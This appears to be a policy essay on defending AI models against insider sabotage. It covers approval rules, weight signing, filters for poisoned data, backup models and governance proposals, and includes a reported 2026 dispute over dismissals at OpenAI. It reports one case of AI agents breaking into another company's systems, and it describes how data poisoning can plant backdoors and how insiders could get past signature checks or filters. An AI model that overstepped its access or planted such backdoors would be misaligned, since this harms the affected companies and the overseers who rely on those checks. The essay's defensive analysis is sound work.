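In software, it is easy to neglect the requirement that both people understand the task. An engineer who approves a colleague's 3,000-line change after reading it for a minute satisfies a rule requiring two approvals without checking the work.

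Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorize changes to datasets and data filters, and that several people approve a model before it enters service. Someone independent should then confirm that the model in service is the one the developer approved. Before training, two people can approve the code, the list of data and the settings, and the computers can block any run that differs from what they approved. Nobody can approve each change to the weights during training, because the software adjusts them automatically many thousands of times. After training, any manual edit to the weights would need two separate approvals.

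If one employee in 1,000 is willing to commit sabotage, the chance that two employees picked at random are both willing is one in a million. But saboteurs don't pick their partners at random, so an engineer shouldn't be able to choose who reviews her work. If the system assigns one of 20 reviewers at random and one of them is her accomplice, she has a 5% chance of getting him. She could keep withdrawing and resubmitting the change until she gets him, so the system also has to record withdrawn requests.

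A rule requiring two approvals restrains an executive only if the second approver doesn't depend on the executive for a job. Otherwise, the executive can order a subordinate to approve. An armed force that buys a model could hold one of the two approvals itself, so that no version could enter service with only the supplier's approval.

### Protecting data and weights

To sign a model, the developer computes a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight in the file changes, then encodes the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can then confirm that the keyholder approved that exact file. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed versions, checked at each stage of development, the most promising defense against someone who replaces the whole model. They also want developers to keep checking models already in use, ideally through hardware that enforces the check.

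Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 types of physical seal used to reveal tampering. Researchers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, without being detected by the usual inspections. A digital signature is far harder to forge than a seal, but an insider doesn't have to forge it if he can use the signing key or switch off the signature check.

Employees sometimes switch off checks for innocent reasons. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, two radiation monitors stood outside a vault of weapons-grade material. Staff turned off the more sensitive one every Thursday because medical work next door kept triggering it, so every insider knew which day to attempt a theft. A developer that skips signature checks whenever a release is late creates the same opportunity for sabotage.

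Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, who changed it and how. Banerjee and Aarne want these records to name the model that wrote any AI-generated text. They cite experiments in which one model acquired another's traits by training on its output, even though the output had no obvious connection to those traits. This happened when both models derived from the same original.

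Filters that remove poisoned training data and records of who added what work better together than separately. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, an attacker needs about 287,000 poisoned tokens, or 250 documents, to plant a backdoor. A filter that removes 99.9% of the poison raises this to 287 million tokens, or about 250,000 documents, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data for a very large model. That may not stop an outsider who can publish on many websites, but the records would make an insider who added that many documents conspicuous. An insider who knows how the filter works might need far fewer documents. An employer can also plant known bad samples to check that nobody has weakened the filter.

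Logs need to be protected from the people whose actions they record. Write-once storage prevents even an administrator from deleting an entry, and a copy stored elsewhere preserves the record if someone destroys the original. Logs catch few people in the act, but they may deter the nonviolent insiders who, in the IAEA's view, fear being identified more than being detected.

Complete records of training would be enormous. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Saving it after each of 100,000 training steps would need 200,000 terabytes. Saving it after every thousandth step would need only 200 terabytes, but investigators couldn't see what happened between saves. They could rerun the training and compare the results, but a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering, since the same recipe usually produces slightly different weights. Banerjee and Aarne want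 research into training methods that give identical results each time, so that an auditor could recognize tampering.

### Screening and supporting staff

Background checks can reveal crimes, debts and undisclosed foreign contacts, but they describe a person's past. The US government now supplements them with continuous vetting, which searches criminal, financial and other records while a person holds a clearance. This catches an arrest or a sudden debt sooner than an investigation every five or ten years would, but it does not reveal a quarrel with a manager or a new political conviction unless someone reports it. People can also avoid a check they know about. According to Bunn and Sagan, the FBI spy Robert Hanssen stayed out of jobs that would have required a lie detector test.

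Unlike any method of detection, supporting staff can work without the employer knowing who the saboteur is. Employers can fix what makes staff unhappy without harming anyone, whereas investigating every unhappy employee would mostly harm innocent people. Bunn and Sagan recommend complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work, and dealing with managers who bully. They say these measures are neither very difficult nor expensive, but admit that nobody knows how much resentment contributes to the most serious acts. Some saboteurs also have political motives that better management would not change, such as Rodney Wilkinson's opposition to apartheid.

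### Independent backups

Backups limit the harm when the other safeguards fail. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI from several developers and have employees use one company's model to check another's. An insider at one company, even its chief executive, would then have to corrupt a rival's model as well.

The best way to combine the two models depends on which error is worse. Suppose each of two missile-warning models has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor that produces a false alarm, and a separate 1% chance of containing one that hides a real attack. If a warning requires both models to agree, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01%, but the chance of missing an attack rises to about 2%. If either model can raise the alarm, these figures are reversed. A weapon should therefore fire only if both models agree, while a disagreement about a warning should go to a person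 who can check the raw data.

The calculation assumes that the models fail independently. Models from two developers that train on the same poisoned web pages could have the same backdoor, a common-mode failure that backups are supposed to prevent. Manual controls and mechanical interlocks avoid this problem, but the organization has to pay for maintenance and regular practice.

### Can extra checks reduce security?

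Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that putting more guards at US nuclear sites, as many experts urged after the attacks of September 11, 2001, could backfire for three reasons. A larger force is more likely to include a traitor, who could disable the rest (common-mode error). Each guard may make less effort because he expects the others to do the work (social shirking). Managers who feel well protected may take more risks (overcompensation).

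Bunn, who later wrote the guide to insider threats with Sagan, replied in the same issue of the journal. He agreed that guards affect one another's performance, but showed that Sagan's figures for shirking depended on an assumption about how much each added guard reduces the effectiveness of the others. Sagan started with one guard who is 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joined. Bunn instead reduced it by 15%, or by 5%, of its current value. The table shows how often at least one guard succeeds, if they fail independently.

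| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard makes things slightly worse, and six guards are useless. In the others, extra guards help a lot at first and then make little difference. Bunn finds the second version more plausible than the first, because many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think those forces are worthless. This is weak evidence, and Bunn acknowledges that no public data exist on the real figures, which he suggests measuring in mock attacks.

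Bunn also gives reasons why a larger guard force might perform better. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, and a very small force may not have enough people to follow a two-person rule. A traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 makes little difference.

A later computer simulation partly supported Sagan. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) found that common-mode error could make a larger force less secure and that shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not have that effect. The simulation tested whether Sagan's reasoning was consistent and used no data from real guards.

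Bunn's point about the traitor among 20 doesn't hold for AI systems. Honest guards can outnumber a traitor in a gunfight, but one administrator with permission to alter a model can corrupt it however many honest colleagues she has. Adding people is therefore dangerous mainly when they get permission to make changes. A reviewer who can only read and reject changes can't corrupt the model himself, although he can let someone else's sabotage through.

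Shirking is harder to avoid. Two reviewers may each assume that the other has read the code, as two FBI-led teams each assumed that the other was monitoring Nidal Hasan's emails before the Fort Hood shooting. Reviewers are less likely to rely on each other in this way if they record their decisions separately and managers occasionally submit a harmless, marked change to see who catches it.

### Slower work and false suspicion

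If 200 engineers each make five changes a week and a proper review takes 20 minutes, reviewing every change would take about 333 hours a week, the work of eight full-time engineers. If only one change in ten affects training data, weights, tests or releases, reviewing just those would take less than one engineer's time. Banerjee and Aarne think lost productivity keeps companies from adopting many integrity measures, so a narrow rule that engineers follow may protect more than a broad one that they evade.

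Employers can also save time by removing bad security rules. Bunn and Sagan quote a security specialist's estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organization are pointless, absurd, ineffective or harmful. The figure is a rule of thumb, but senseless rules could plausibly do harm, because people who have to follow them may stop taking the other rules seriously.

False accusations do far more harm to the people accused. In 1999 US prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, with mishandling nuclear secrets, after an investigation into Chinese spying. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one of 59 counts. The judge apologized for his treatment. Lee had taken classified material without permission, but the government never proved that he intended to give it to China.

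Suspicion based on nationality is also inefficient. Suppose one of a company's 10,000 employees is a saboteur, and 1,000 of the employees have family ties to a rival state. Even if there is an 80% chance that the saboteur is among those 1,000, each of them has only a 1 in 1,250 chance of being the saboteur. Dismissing all 1,000 would remove a tenth of the staff and still leave a 20% chance that the saboteur remained. Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, two of the most damaging spies in US history, were both born in the United States.

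Managers can make the opposite mistake. According to Bunn and Sagan, some officers feared that disciplining Hasan for his statements would look like discrimination against a Muslim. A rule based on conduct that applies to everyone gives managers some protection against both mistakes.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company that investigates leaks may also frighten people who report wrongdoing. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Nobody has accused them of sabotage. The company began looking for a leak after a September article described the design of its Astra model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

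OpenAI suspected the three of giving an outside safety researcher information about its model designs. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says that they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them "for raising safety concerns or speaking out." Its investigation confirmed the violations, according to a company statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

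The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job," according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. A letter from the three says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

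It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. Someone hiding a leak might use disappearing messages, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in keeping its designs secret. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems but also told employees not to share model architectures with them, Hindustan Times reports. But a company can enforce a genuine rule more readily against people it finds troublesome.

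The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If so, the dismissals, justified or not, have made OpenAI less secure against some insiders. An engineer who sees a colleague tampering with a model may hesitate to report it if she doesn't know what got other people fired. That hesitation matters most when the insider is an executive, because executives can overrule nearly every internal safeguard but still need engineers to do the work. OpenAI would reduce the fear without giving up secrecy if it gave written reasons for dismissals, allowed appeals to someone outside management and listed clearly what staff may tell evaluators.

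### What governments require

Since 2011, a US executive order has required federal agencies that use classified networks to run insider-threat programs. Minimum standards issued in 2012 require each agency to put a senior official in charge, train its staff and monitor activity on those networks. Contractors with access to classified information have had to run their own programs since 2016. These rules mainly protect secrets. They don't apply to a commercial developer that does no classified work, even if an armed force later buys a system built on its model.

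The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, begins to fill this gap. It directs the Pentagon to write a security framework for AI contractors that covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering, and to build the framework into its purchasing rules. It also requires a department-wide policy on the security of the AI systems the Pentagon uses. Congress left most of the details to the Pentagon, so the act doesn't specify, for example, how many people must approve a supplier's change to a model's weights.

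California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing employees who work on catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law might not protect an employee who reported such a danger to an outside evaluator such as METR, because evaluators aren't on that list.

### What RAND and IAPS propose

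*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then compares four ways to govern the security of AI developers.

| Approach | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by law | High | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
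| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues don't choose one, because the choice depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become. The legal option has an advantage against insider sabotage because, in their outline, it is the only one that protects whistleblowers, and it also provides for government inspections that an executive couldn't cancel. Under the voluntary option, the government could still give developers access to its personnel vetting. That might help find foreign recruits, but it could also bring the problems of the Lee case into private companies.

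Banerjee and Aarne, writing for IAPS, make four recommendations to the US government:

- It should run mock attacks on AI developers, with intelligence agencies testing the computer systems and specialist firms trying to corrupt models.
- NIST should write voluntary standards in three levels, the first of which would cover disgruntled employees and criminal groups.
- The Department of Homeland Security should set up a center where developers and security agencies share information about attacks, with protection from antitrust law.
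- Government research agencies should fund work on detecting corrupted models, securing AI infrastructure and safely using models that may be corrupted.

The mock attacks are modeled on Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on US infrastructure and military networks. The exercise's findings helped lead to the creation of US Cyber Command. Banerjee and Aarne would start with one or two volunteer companies and consider making participation mandatory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts. The specialist firms would first attack with full access and full knowledge of the defenses, then repeat the attack with less of both.

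These tests are probably the most useful of the four recommendations for insider sabotage, because they would measure how often reviewers and testers catch a corrupted model, which threat modelers now have to guess. Most of the tests would run on copies of a company's systems, since a mistake in a real training run could cost millions of dollars. An engineer reviewing changes to a copy may be more alert than usual, so the measured catch rates could be too high.
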